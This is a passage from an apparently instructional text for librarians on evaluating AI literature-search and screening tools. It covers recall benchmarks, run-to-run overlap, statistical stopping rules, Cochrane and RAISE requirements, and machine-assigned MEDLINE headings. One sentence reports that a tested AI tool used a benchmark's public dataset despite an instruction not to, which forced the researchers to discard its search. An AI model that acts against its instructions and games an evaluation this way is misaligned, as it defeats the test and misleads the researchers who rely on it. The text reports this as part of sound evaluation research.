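Most readers only need a sound, current source that supports the claim. A student who wants to say that volunteers run some school libraries can open Report G, read the passage and cite it. Her essay is the same whether the model used the report or added the citation afterwards. A librarian doing routine checks of a library's assistant can likewise stop after the fourth check.

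Causal use matters when the library has to make a claim about the system. If a supplier promises that its answers draw only on licensed content, supporting citations can't confirm this, because a model could write every answer from its training data and still find a matching record to cite. Causal use also matters when a library removes a retracted article from its index. If the model learned the article's findings in training, it may repeat them with a different citation, and the library will need to warn readers or have the supplier block the statement.

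The test is also worth running when readers can't easily judge whether a source supports the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) says the assumption that a cited document influenced the answer is unverified, and calls the distinction between citation and influence vital in law and medicine. Wallat and colleagues argue that documents in these fields can be so complex that simply comparing them with the answer may not be enough. A removal test can show a law librarian that a cited judgment had no effect on the answer, but someone with legal training still has to read the judgment to decide whether it supports the statement.

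## Measuring what an AI search misses and whether it repeats

Highlighted words, attributions, removal tests and citation checks all start from a document that the search returned, so they cannot reveal documents it missed. To find those, the librarian needs a list of relevant documents that did not come from the tool.

### Why AI searches lack a useful hit count

Searchers have long used the number of hits to judge a query, broadening it after zero results and narrowing it after a million. Tay (2025), in *The Case of the Vanishing Hit Count*, explains why a Boolean database can supply that number almost instantly. Its index lists the documents that contain each word. To count the matches for *school AND library AND closures*, the software only has to find the documents that appear on all three lists.

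Dense retrieval has no clear line between a match and a non-match, because every document resembles the query to some degree. To count matches, a supplier would have to choose an arbitrary similarity threshold, such as 0.8, and compare the query with 200 million papers, which would be slow and take a lot of computing power. The software therefore returns a fixed number of the closest documents, known as the top k. SciSpace's standard search and Web of Science's Smart Search always show 100 results, so a student would see the same number for a topic with 15 relevant papers as for one with 3,000. Many systems also save time by approximating which documents are closest, so even the top 100 may omit some that belong there.

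Deep search tools, which search repeatedly and have a language model judge the candidates, do show totals that vary. According to Tay, the total may be the number of papers the tool evaluated before reaching a time limit, or the number that passed its relevance threshold before it stopped. Undermind, one such tool, also estimates how much of the relevant literature in its index it has found. In one of Tay's searches, the estimate was 66 percent. The estimate can help a user decide whether to extend the search, but it comes from the supplier's own statistical model and does not cover papers outside the index.

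None of these numbers measures recall. Even a Boolean count includes irrelevant documents that match the query and leaves out relevant ones that use other words.

### How to run a benchmark test

To measure what a tool misses, a librarian compares its results with a benchmark, a set of documents that people have already judged relevant:

1. Choose real queries, and write down what would count as a relevant document for each.
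2. Build the benchmark by searching several databases, following citations and asking a subject specialist. Record each paper's DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code for a publication.
3. Fix the search limits, the length of the list, the account and the library login. Note the date and save the supplier's documentation.
4. Run each query several times with identical wording, and save every list in full.
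5. Match the lists to the benchmark by DOI, then by title for papers without one.
6. Judge the papers that aren't in the benchmark by the same written standard.

If a safety filter blocks a query, the librarian records a refusal instead of zero recall.

She also needs more than one query and should report the spread of results as well as the average. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tested searches that a language model had written for 81 published reviews. Average recall was 62 percent, but 35 searches found every target paper and 18 found none. After the researchers changed how the model broke down each review question, average recall rose to 87 percent and only three searches found none of the target papers.

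A completed literature review can serve as a benchmark for an AI search tool, provided that the tool can't copy from it. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, had to discard one tool's search because the tool had used the benchmark's public dataset despite an instruction not to.

### An invented test

Suppose the librarian's benchmark on school library closures and reading holds 40 papers. The tool returns 20 papers, 12 of which are in the benchmark. She runs the same query again and gets 20 papers, 11 of which were in the first list. Together, the two lists hold 20 + 20 − 11 = 29 different papers.

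| Measure | Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative recall | 12/40 = 30% | The tool's list lacks 28 papers that the librarian found | Whether the tool never found them or ranked them too low |
| Ceiling | 20/40 = 50% | No list of 20 could include more than half of the benchmark | Whether a longer list would have included more |
| Overlap between runs | 11/29 = 38% | Nine of the 20 papers changed | Whether the new papers are better or worse |

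The eight papers outside the benchmark may still be relevant. If four of them meet the librarian's standard, precision is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent, and her own search missed at least four relevant papers. If she adds those four to the benchmark, recall rises to 16 out of 44, or 36 percent. That figure is biased in the tool's favor because she added only papers that the tool found. She should report both figures and explain how she got them.

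She can also roughly estimate how incomplete her benchmark is. It contains 12 of the 16 relevant papers the tool found, or 75 percent. If it also contains 75 percent of all the relevant papers, there are about 53 in total. The true number is probably higher, since both searches are likely to find the same well-known papers.

*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues that the reference lists of published papers are not a ground truth for literature search. On a benchmark of 250 papers, a system that read the whole query paper and followed the bibliographies of the papers it retrieved raised recall from below 20 percent to above 80 percent. A high score on such a test means the system found much of what authors chose to cite, but authors can overlook relevant work.

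An overlap of 38 percent can sound worse than it is, because the formula counts each replacement twice, once for the paper that left the list and once for the paper that joined it. More than half of the first list appeared again. On a topic with 200 relevant papers, two very different lists of 20 could both be excellent. High overlap doesn't prove quality, because a tool can return the same poor list every time.

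Two runs can have the same recall but find different papers. If the second list also contains 12 of the 40 benchmark papers, each run has a recall of 30 percent. If only seven of those 12 were in the first list, the two runs together find 17 papers, for a recall of 42.5 percent. A user who searches once gets only 30 percent, so the librarian should report recall for single runs as well as for the combined lists.

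### What library evaluations found

Leon and Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, followed a procedure much like this one. They compared four widely available AI tools, either asking for papers in ordinary language or having the tool translate the request into a Boolean query, which they ran in the Scopus database. The baseline was librarians' searches of Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. After screening and quality appraisal, the final set held 37 studies. If that set was the benchmark, a run limited to 20 records could find at most 54 percent of it.

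Leon and Kudelka checked whether each record had a traceable DOI, whether the DOI led to the right work, and whether the author, title and other details were accurate. They also compared repeated runs. Across sixteen runs, searches in ordinary language often returned fewer records than requested, faulty references kept appearing, and few of the results matched the librarians' set. With Boolean queries, more runs finished and more records could be checked, but the results still changed between runs. Leon and Kudelka conclude that correct records do not guarantee a stable set. A student could verify all 20 references in a list and still get a noticeably different list from the same search the next day.

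Sixteen runs split equally among four tools and two ways of querying would give only two runs per combination. That is enough to detect a change but not to estimate how often changes happen.

For *AI-Infused Discovery Environments*, Galbreath, England and colleagues (2025) at Washington State University took 103 queries from Primo's report of searches that had returned nothing. They used this report because they wanted natural-language queries, and people who type whole questions into an ordinary search often get no results. As described earlier, Primo Research Assistant and the librarians' searches both had a precision of about 46 percent on these queries but shared few titles.

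This is a good result for the people who typed those failed queries, because the ordinary search had given them nothing. But the sample doesn't represent all users. Tay considers people who type reasonably simple keywords the largest and most important group, and their searches seldom appear in a report of zero results. Established academic search engines also share few of their top results with one another, so the low overlap isn't peculiar to AI. The study had no independent benchmark, so it can't show how many relevant papers both searches missed.

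Galbreath and colleagues found the assistant's written overviews largely helpful for learning about the sources, though the overviews sometimes misrepresented how a source related to the topic. They found retrieval neither clearly better nor clearly worse, and then turned to usability testing. WSU Libraries has since asked students, faculty and staff to try the assistant and a second tool, Ask Anything, before deciding whether to add either to its main search.

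Goldman, Turnbow and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego tested consistency more directly in *Assessing the Quality of the Primo AI Research Assistant*. They took research questions, typical of general writing assignments, that people had sent to the library's enquiry service, and entered each one into the assistant's beta version five times with the same wording. The five recommended sources varied between runs, and the summary could change with them.

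The librarians scored the sources from 0 to 3 on three criteria:

| Criterion | What earned a 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | All five sources address the topic | 1.65 |
| Type of information | The relevant sources together supply data, argument and background | 2.7 |
| Access | Every relevant source has a direct link to its full text | 2.15 |

For relevance, three or four suitable sources earned a score of 2, and two suitable sources earned a 1. 55 percent of the results passed, and the team advised against switching on the assistant in its current state for such assignments. The reviewers had trouble applying the rubric consistently, so the pass rate depends partly on who did the scoring.

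The two universities' findings are more similar than their conclusions suggest. If 46 percent of sources are relevant, a list of five contains two to three relevant ones on average, which would score 1 or 2 on San Diego's rubric. Goldman and colleagues judged the assistant against what a student needs, while Washington State judged it against another search. San Diego's test does not show whether students would have done better with the ordinary search box.

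### Why repeated runs differ

Part of the variation comes from the language model that writes the query. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports 4,104 experiments on eight models, with settings that should have made the output repeatable. Models that companies host and rent out reproduced their output only 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 95.6 percent for models running on local machines. Suppliers of library tools often rent hosted models, so they can't promise identical queries by choosing the right settings. However, a search can be repeatable without identical queries, since two differently worded queries can retrieve the same papers.

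Saving the rewritten query removes some of this variation. In Tay's *The reproducibility and interpretability of academic Ai search engines*, the first eight results from Web of Science Research Assistant were the same, and in the same order, as those from running its displayed query in the ordinary database. A librarian can therefore repeat that search even if the assistant would write a different query next time. Running the saved query in Primo repeats the first search but not the reranking. Scopus AI runs a dense retrieval search alongside its Boolean one, so the saved query accounts for only part of the results.

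The problem is harder in research agents, where a small difference in an early search can change every later one. *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reduced variation by 22 percent on average by making the model write in a fixed structure and combining several generated queries. In his conference talk *Does Agentic Deep Search Converge?* (2026), Tay asked whether such tools return the same core papers when a user repeats or rewords a question. He has called the results of his small study of Undermind and Consensus "interestingly wrong" and plans to write them up.

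Repeated runs on the same day cannot detect changes that a supplier makes later. *A longitudinal study of subject headings created by generative AI models* repeats its prompts every two weeks and compares the suggested search terms with those in peer-reviewed searches. A library could regularly rerun a small part of its benchmark in the same way, and rerun the whole benchmark if the results change.

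### Tests against completed reviews

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested the paid version of Elicit against four completed health reviews in February and March 2025. For each question, Elicit picked the 500 papers it ranked most relevant, scored them against the inclusion criteria and kept those above a threshold. When it kept papers that a review had not included, Lau and Golder asked the review team whether those papers qualified. Eleven did, and the figures below include them in the benchmark.

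| Topic of review | Known eligible studies | Kept by Elicit | Elicit's recall | Original search's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 16 | 27.6% | 96.6% |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes | 51 | 13 | 25.5% | 98.0% |
| Drugs in fertility treatment | 52 | 36 | 69.2% | 92.3% |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 16 | 35.6% | 91.1% |

Elicit missed 125 studies that the original reviews had included. Of these, 91 never reached its list of 500, and it rejected the other 34 during screening. Most of the 91 were in Semantic Scholar, the database that Elicit searches, so gaps in that database account for only a small part of the missed studies. The screening was also inconsistent. Elicit gave two copies of the same paper different scores, keeping one and rejecting the other, and it kept nine papers from before 2015 although the criteria excluded them.

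The original searches' average recall of 94.5 percent is probably too high, because most of the known studies came from those searches. A fairer estimate is 86 percent, the share of eligible studies kept by Elicit that the original searches had also found (70 of 81).

Lau and Golder also report that Elicit's precision averaged 41.8 percent, against 7.55 percent for the original searches. This comparison favours Elicit because Elicit had already screened its list, while the reviewers had yet to screen the records from the original searches. On vaping, at least 27 of Elicit's 500 unscreened papers were eligible, or 5.4 percent, compared with 14.7 percent of the records from the original search. Across the four topics, Elicit's unscreened lists averaged about 6 percent precision.

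The product has changed since that test. Tay later wrote that, for systematic reviews, even tools such as Elicit now use language models mostly to screen papers and extract data, and rely on Boolean queries on PubMed for the search itself.

Al Kalbani and colleagues tested more recent tools in July and August 2026. Their benchmark was a published review of 102 articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. They asked five tools to find as many of these articles as possible. They then reran two of the tools, with and without a university library login.

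| Tool | Articles found, of 102 | After library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude (web) | 7 | Not tested |

The five tools together found 57 articles without the login. Gemini reported 35 but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19. A library should insist on a complete list before counting any results. Each tool ran only once on each task, so some of the differences between tools may be due to chance.

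The tools also missed articles for reasons other than subscriptions. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles, even though most were free to read. Codex found eight of them. Many older articles in the journal *Weather* exist online only as scanned images, which a text search can't read. The tools found 78 percent of articles from 2020 onwards but only 48 percent of those from 1995 to 2019.

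The task was also unusual. Of the 102 articles, 84 mention the phrase only in passing, and a search of titles and abstracts would miss many of them however well it ranked results. Students seldom need every mention of a phrase, so these recall figures don't predict how the tools would do on an ordinary topic. The effect of the login is more likely to apply elsewhere. Librarians should test with the same access their readers have, because a test on the open web may measure the website's restrictions more than the tool.

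### When good early results are enough

In *AI Academic Search and the Missing Middle of Literature Discovery*, Tay argues that librarians underrate AI search because they judge it by two tasks that don't suit it. Almost any database will supply a few usable sources for a first-year essay on a common topic, while even the best AI tools miss too much for a systematic review, which aims to find every relevant study. The ordinary literature review in a thesis, article or grant application falls between these. Its author needs the main debates, methods and findings and has limited time to read, so 40 relevant papers among the first 50 may be more useful than another hundred scattered through a list of thousands.

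Tay himself ran one broad query five times on several tools. The topic had more than 200 potentially relevant papers. Only Undermind's results stayed highly relevant through the first 50, while those of other respected tools barely did so through the first 10 or 20. He also reports that doctoral students and faculty use Undermind heavily and want to keep it. Their heavy use is good evidence that the tool saves them time, but it doesn't show how much the tool misses.

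Undermind's test of its own search tool is weaker than it looks because it could not reveal relevant papers that the tool's classifier wrongly rejects. The company took about 300 queries that scientists had submitted to it in late 2023 and compared its results for each with the first pages of five Google Scholar searches. It judged both sets of results with the same relevance classifier that the tool uses, so a wrongly rejected paper would be missing from Undermind's list and would also earn Google Scholar no credit.

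A library can test Tay's claim by marking the papers in its benchmark that no competent review could omit. If the librarian in the invented test marks six of her 40 papers as essential and the tool finds five of them, its recall is 83 percent for essential papers and 30 percent overall. The first figure is more useful for an ordinary literature review, though she would still want to know why the tool missed the sixth. In the test by Al Kalbani and colleagues, individual tools found between 4 and 12 of the 18 articles that discussed the Spanish plume in substance. The prompt asked for as many articles as possible, and asking for the most important ones might have worked better, but a tool can clearly miss central papers as well as marginal ones.

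A student writing a short essay needs relevant sources but hardly needs a complete set. Relevance is the easier test, but San Diego's results show that a tool can still fail it. Repeatability matters more when a teacher wants a whole class to start from the same sources than when each student works alone.

By the standard that Lau and Golder cite, a systematic review needs at least 90 percent recall. Other researchers must also be able to repeat its search. AI tools can still help reviewers estimate the size of a literature, find a few starting papers, or look for studies that the main search missed. The EPPI Centre, which specialises in evidence reviews, suggests using agentic search tools for background material and for tracking citations at the final stage of screening. Reviewers need other methods to estimate how many relevant records remain unread during that screening.

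Completeness can also matter outside systematic reviews. A doctoral student who writes that nobody has measured how school library closures affect reading is making a claim about every existing paper. A search that returns twenty relevant papers can't support that claim, even if it returns the same twenty on every run.

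## Deciding when people can stop screening ranked records

Searches for a systematic review are deliberately broad, so most of the records they return are irrelevant. Reviewers screen the records by reading titles and abstracts, then read the full text of those that look relevant. Machine learning can rank the records most likely to be relevant first or reject the unlikely ones. Both save work by leaving some records unread, so reviewers need to know how many relevant studies those records might contain.

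### How people and the model take turns

Suppose a librarian works on a review of school library closures and the search has returned 10,000 records (all figures for this review are invented). Her team screens them in a loop:

1. People label a few records, including at least one relevant and one irrelevant record.
2. A model learns from the labels and puts the unread records in order, with those most likely to be relevant first.
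3. People read and label the next batch from the top, say 50 records.
4. The model learns from the new labels and reorders the rest.
5. The team repeats steps 3 and 4 until it meets its stopping rule.

This method is called active learning. Grainger and Singsaas's *Guide to Using AI in Literature Searching and Screening for Evidence Syntheses* lists ASReview, a free tool with exportable logs, among the programs that use it. After reading 3,000 records, the team has found 190 relevant ones. If the collection holds about 200 relevant records, reading 3,000 in random order would have found about 60.

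The model only changes the order of the records, and people decide whether to include each one they read. But when the team stops screening, it excludes the other 7,000 records unread.

The first labels can affect which records are left unscreened. Grainger and Singsaas warn that a model trained on early decisions may exclude relevant but atypical studies. If the team's first relevant examples all measure test scores, studies that interview pupils may stay near the bottom of the ranking, where nobody will label one and correct the model. Starting with varied examples reduces this risk.

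### When a language model makes the decision

A language model can screen records without any labels. It receives the review's criteria and a record, and returns "include" or "exclude", often with a reason. Because it does this for all 10,000 records, people have to decide how many of its decisions to check rather than when to stop screening.

Wrong exclusions are harder to catch than wrong inclusions, because someone will read the full text of the included records anyway. *Improving Evidence Synthesis with Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the developers of the method it evaluates, reports a screening sensitivity (recall) of 97.2 percent and a specificity (the share of irrelevant records the model rejects) of 96.84 percent. At those rates, if 200 of the 10,000 records are relevant, the model would include about 504 records, 310 of them wrongly, and exclude 9,496, about six of them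 wrongly. A librarian who checks all 504 inclusions would remove the 310 errors but find none of the six missing studies.

Flemyng and Lenkewitz's training slides on choosing AI tools, *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, describe two ways to divide the work between a tool and a review team. If the tool performs well enough, it makes the decisions, and the team flags disagreements and can audit every decision. Otherwise the tool only makes suggestions and the team decides. The second arrangement formally gives people more control, but a reviewer who sees "exclude" before reading the abstract may simply agree. Hiding the suggestion until she has recorded her own decision keeps it from influencing her.

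### What each stopping rule guarantees

EPPI-Centre's *Stopping Criteria for Priority Screening* states that there are "no hard and fast rules" for stopping. The three rules in the table are common, but only the last is based on measuring what the unread records contain.

| Rule | When the team stops | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run of irrelevant records | After, for instance, 100 in a row | Nothing about recall by itself | A group of unusual studies lies further down |
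| Target count | After finding a set share of the expected total | Only as much as the estimate of the total | The estimate is too low, or too high to reach |
| Random sample of the unread | When a sample shows that few relevant records remain | An upper limit on missed records, at a stated confidence | The sample is too small, or its readers miss relevant records |

The run rule is simple and needs no extra reading, but it can miss many relevant records. If the ranking works well, the records further down are no more likely to be relevant than the 100 the team has just read. Even then, a run of 100 irrelevant records is compatible with a rate of almost 3 percent, or about 200 relevant records among 7,000. A run of 500 lowers that limit to about 40. These limits do not hold if the ranking has put one kind of study near the bottom.

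To set a target count, the team first estimates how many relevant records exist. It might read 500 records chosen at random from a collection of 10,000, find 10 relevant ones, estimate a total of 200 and decide to stop after finding 190, or 95 percent. But an estimate based on only 10 relevant records is imprecise. The total could be as high as 337 (the 95 percent upper limit), in which case finding 190 would be a recall of only 56 percent. If the total were actually 180, the team would never reach its target and would read all 10,000 records.

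### Sampling the unread records

The librarian has a computer pick 600 of the 7,000 unread records at random and asks two people to read them. They find one relevant record. At that rate, the 7,000 records contain about 12 relevant ones, including the one they found. Before this check, the team had therefore found 190 of about 202 relevant records, a recall of about 94 percent.

That estimate depends heavily on luck, because a slightly different sample might have contained none or three. To find how bad the situation could be, she looks for the share of relevant records, r, at which a sample this good would be rare:

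(1 − r)^600 + 600 × r × (1 − r)^599 = 0.05

The left side is the chance that 600 records contain at most one relevant record. It equals 5 percent when r is 0.79 percent, which is about 55 of the 7,000 records. So with 95 percent confidence, the team missed no more than 55 relevant records, and recall was at least about 77 percent. The recall estimate of 94 percent meets the 90 percent standard that Lau and Golder cite for systematic reviews, but the lower limit is well below it.

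| Records sampled | Relevant records in sample | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall | Upper limit on number missed | Lower limit on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 35 | 84% |
| 600 | 1 | 12 | 94% | 55 | 77% |
| 600 | 3 | 35 | 84% | 90 | 68% |
| 1,800 | 3 | 12 | 94% | 30 | 86% |

The formula assumes an infinite number of unread records, which makes the limits slightly too conservative. An exact calculation for 7,000 records gives a limit of 53 missed records instead of 55.

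Even if a sample of 600 unread records contains no relevant ones, it cannot establish 90 percent recall. To establish 95 percent recall by this method, the team would have to read about 2,100 unread records without finding a relevant one. That would bring the total read to 5,100 of the 10,000 records and reduce the share left unread from 70 percent to 49 percent.

The 95 percent confidence also holds only if the team samples once. If the team keeps screening another 500 records and sampling again until a sample looks good enough, it has several chances to pass by luck. Five independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing, have a 23 percent chance of at least one wrong pass. The team should therefore write the sample size and the required limit into its protocol before it starts, and use a stricter confidence level if it plans more than one sample.

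Recall here means recall among the 10,000 records, since the sample can't include studies that the original search missed.

The same calculation works for a language model's exclusions. Suppose the librarian checked a random sample of 600 of the 9,496 records the model excluded in the earlier example and found none relevant. The upper limit would be 47 missed studies, although the model had missed only six, so the librarian couldn't rule out recall as low as about 80 percent. A sample of this size could reveal that a model had missed many studies, but it would be too small to confirm high recall.

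### What studies have measured

*Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, by Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, is the broadest recent survey of the evidence. It covers 222 studies published from January 2021 to early 2025. The most studied task was screening titles and abstracts, which 137 of the studies examined. The survey counts studies without combining their results, so it gives no average recall.

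| What the studies did | Number of 222 |
|---|---|
| Reported recall, under the name "sensitivity" | 50 |
| Reported recall, under the name "recall" | 51 |
| Measured agreement between people and the AI tool | 12 |
| Reported work saved, with the measure described below | 9 |
| Tested a tool in a randomised trial | 1 |
| Compared older machine learning tools with language models | 0 |

At most 101 of the 137 screening studies reported recall under either name, so at least 36 did not report it. Without recall, other measures can mislead. A tool that rejected all 10,000 records in the invented review would be 98 percent accurate, because only about 2 percent are relevant.

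The survey's own screening also shows why a reader should check the methods. Harasgama and colleagues write in the abstract that two reviewers screened the records independently, but their methods section describes one reviewer screening titles and abstracts and another screening full texts. If the methods section is right, no second reviewer checked the 7,499 records that the first reviewer excluded.

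The nine studies used Work Saved over Sampling, which measures how much reading a tool avoids while still finding all or most relevant studies. The usual formula subtracts the share of records that a team reading in random order could leave unread at the same recall from the share left unread with the tool. In the invented review, 64 percent of the records are unread after the sample of 600. With the one extra find, estimated recall is about 95 percent. A team reading in random order could leave 5 percent unread at that recall, so the work saved is 64 minus 5, or 59 percent. At the lower limit for recall, the work saved is only 42 percent. A supplier's claim about work saved is therefore incomplete without the recall and its margin of error.

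*Streamlining systematic reviews with large language models using prompt engineering* (2025) compared people working with a model, people working alone and a language model working alone. It reused 14,439 records from a completed review of vitamin D and falls. Rayyan, a screening program, rated the records. At the stricter threshold, people read only records rated "undecided" or better, and at the more cautious one, they also read those rated "likely to exclude".

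| Arrangement | Records people read | Hours of reading | Relevant studies kept, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 14,439 | 144.4 | 20, by definition |
| People with Rayyan, strict setting | 5,470 | 54.7 | 19 |
| People with Rayyan, cautious setting | 8,131 | 81.3 | 20 |
| Language model alone | 0 | 0 (2 hours of computing) | 20 |

Each of the two Rayyan totals includes 2,000 records beyond those left after automated screening, apparently the ones people labelled to train the tool. Switching to the cautious setting recovered one study but required people to read 2,661 more records. The language model kept 3,280 records for the next stage, and reviewing them may offset some of the work it saved.

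These results support using a model to reduce reading, but less strongly than they seem to. The reading times all work out to exactly 100 records an hour, so they look calculated from a fixed speed rather than measured. The original reviewers' decisions were treated as correct, so none of their mistakes could be counted. There were also only 20 relevant studies, too few to tell a good screener from a mediocre one. A tool that misses 14 percent of relevant studies would still find all 20 about 5 percent of the time.

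To show with 95 percent confidence that a tool's recall is at least 95 percent, a team needs at least 59 relevant records and no misses. None of the four health reviews in Lau and Golder's test of Elicit had that many eligible studies. Many teams therefore can't validate a tool to this standard within a single review.

A larger trial, the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods (CESAR), is under way to address this. It tests AI tools in real updates of systematic reviews of health research published by the organisation Cochrane (protocol by Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*). The trial will include about 15 updates, and it can drop weak tools and add new ones. Nested Knowledge, which supplies one of the first two tools chosen, said in its guide *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* that it expected interim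 analyses in mid-2026.

### What Cochrane and RAISE require

Callaghan, Müller-Hansen, Bond and nine colleagues wrote in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024) that review guidelines did not yet approve using machine learning to reduce human screening, because of uncertainty about missed studies. The main organisations have since set out conditions for using AI.

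Flemyng (2025) and twelve colleagues wrote a joint position statement for Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, four bodies that publish or support systematic reviews. It allows authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They remain responsible for the result, must keep human oversight, and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including judgements about whether a study is eligible. The report should give:

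- the tool's name, version and date of use
- what the authors used it for
- evidence that it is sound and suits this review
- any financial or other interest the authors have in it
- its limitations and their likely effect

If a team leaves 7,000 records unread because a ranker put them last, the ranker has influenced 7,000 judgements about eligibility. This duty therefore applies even though the ranker only changed the reading order, and the team should report the ranker along with the stopping rule.

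The position statement builds on guidance called Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE), which more than 30 authors from review organisations have developed in three papers. *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, a presentation by Thomas and Hair of the EPPI Centre, one of whom helped to lead RAISE from the start, summarises its four recommendations to reviewers: stay responsible for the review, report AI use openly, follow ethical and legal standards, and help the field to learn. Thomas and Hair place any use of AI in screening in the category "requires validation within the review", which means that reviewers have to test whether the tool works on their own topic, since good results on drug trials may not carry over to school libraries. When AI helps to draft text or translate search queries, people must verify the output.

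In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, explains how a team applies the guidance. The team first examines the tool's purpose, training and test data, validation, usability and terms, then decides whether to proceed, proceed with mitigations or not proceed. Reasons to refuse a tool include performance claims that rest only on the developer's own studies and decisions that cannot be audited. The current recommendation for every tool based on a language model is to proceed with mitigations, either having people verify its outputs or validating the tool within the review.

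Flemyng adds that a team meeting the other expectations (responsibility, rigour and reporting) has also met the one for human oversight. Oversight in this sense is a conscious, justified decision to use the tool, so readers of a review shouldn't assume that a person has read each excluded record.

The guidance sets no minimum recall because the field has not agreed on one, so CESAR had to set its own limits. It drops a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80 percent, or if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is below 95 percent. A tool that finds 17 of 20 relevant studies has a sensitivity of 85 percent and stays in, because its interval reaches almost 97 percent. A tool that finds 170 of 200 has the same sensitivity but is dropped, because its interval ends at about 90 percent. A weak tool is therefore more likely to pass this rule when the test is small. That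 is reasonable in a trial that will collect more data, but it would be a poor way for a single review team to approve a tool.

A guide from the supplier Nested Knowledge quotes RAISE as calling stopping rules for ranked screening "largely overconfident". Nested Knowledge stresses that the guide is only its own reading of RAISE and that it has no connection with the project. On that reading, teams that use ranked screening should state its limitations. The team in the invented review could do this by reporting "estimated recall 94 percent, lower limit 77 percent" instead of "we stopped when few relevant records remained".

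### Human error and repeated machine error

People miss relevant studies too. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* reports a randomised trial in which each participant completed a training exercise and then screened 100 abstracts on either a drug or a public health topic. The researchers compared their decisions with two published reviews. The participants came from an online crowd platform, so specialists working on their own review might do better. People might also do worse when they have thousands of abstracts to screen instead of 100. Flemyng's position statement cites the 13 percent figure and suggests AI as a second reviewer in rapid reviews, where often only one person screens the abstracts.

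The trial weakens the case for requiring a model to be perfect. If one person would miss 26 of 200 relevant studies and a model would miss six, rejecting the model because it makes mistakes would leave the review less complete.

The harm also depends on which studies are missed. A tired reviewer may overlook a few interview studies and a few surveys, which may hardly change the review's conclusions. But a model that misreads a criterion will probably misread it in every record. If it takes "school library" to exclude schools that call theirs a "learning commons", the review loses all the studies of those schools and may wrongly report that nobody has studied them. Other teams that use the same model and similar instructions could lose the same studies.

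A second reader helps only if the two readers make different mistakes. If two people each missed 13 percent of the relevant studies independently, both would miss the same 1.7 percent, or about three studies in 200. People share some mistakes, for instance when an abstract is vague, so the true figure would be higher. Running the same model twice may barely help, since it is likely to repeat its mistakes. A person and a model should share fewer mistakes, which is the best argument for using AI as a second reviewer. The team benefits only if it keeps every record that either reviewer includes, or has a third reader settle disagreements.

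The trial measured human error directly, while the argument about repeated machine error rests mostly on how such systems work. The position statement warns of bias from training or testing a tool only on English or open-access material, and Grainger and Singsaas give a similar warning about language and region, but neither gives a rate. Repeated errors are also easier to correct, because a team that discovers one can change the instructions and rerun the model on every record within hours, which it can't do for a reviewer's scattered lapses.

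A team can look for repeated errors by checking groups of records that a model might rank too low, such as older studies, those without an English abstract and those that use unusual terms. If 140 of the 7,000 unread records in the invented review have no English abstract, the random sample of 600 would contain only about 12 of them, too few to show whether the ranker had placed relevant studies in that group too low. Reading all 140 would show this and take less than a quarter as long as reading the sample.

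## Reviewing subject headings assigned by machine

A subject heading is a term from a fixed list that describes what a document is about. MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical articles, takes its headings from Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). People used to choose the headings for each record. Software now suggests or assigns many of them, and its mistakes affect later searches that rely on headings.

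### How a heading error becomes a search error

Suppose a report on the closure of school "learning commons" never uses the words "school library". A search for the heading *School libraries* will find the report only if its record has that heading. If the software left the heading out, the search returns 39 records instead of 40, and nothing on the screen shows that one is missing. A wrong heading is easier to notice because it puts an irrelevant record among the results.

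A subject heading is sometimes the only way to find a document. Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, cite an article on the genetics of epilepsy whose title and abstract do not mention Black or African American people. Its record includes the heading for them because of content in the full text. No MEDLINE platform lets users search the full text, so a search for research on this group would miss the article if it lacked the heading.

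A wrong heading can also cause a search filter to remove a relevant record. MEDLINE has "check tags", which are headings such as *Humans*, *Male* and *Adolescent* that describe a study's participants. Reviewers often exclude animal research by removing records with the heading *Animals* but not *Humans*. If the software assigns *Animals* to a clinical trial and omits *Humans*, the filter removes the trial. In *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, a review of 64 publications, Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026) warn that Cochrane's filter for human studies may be less reliable for records indexed from 2019 to 2024.

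A librarian can look for some omissions by searching for records that have "school library" in the title but lack the heading *School libraries*. Each result is a possible indexing error. The search will miss a report on learning commons that has neither the phrase in its title nor the heading.

### Three ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Closest example | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
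| The machine suggests headings and a cataloguer decides | MEDLINE from 2002, before full automation | Wrong suggestions that the cataloguer accepted, and headings that neither thought of |
| The machine assigns headings and staff check a sample | Digital publications at the German National Library, where cataloguing experts give regular feedback | Errors in records outside the sample |
| The machine assigns headings and staff correct only flagged records | MEDLINE since April 2022 | Errors in records that no rule flags |

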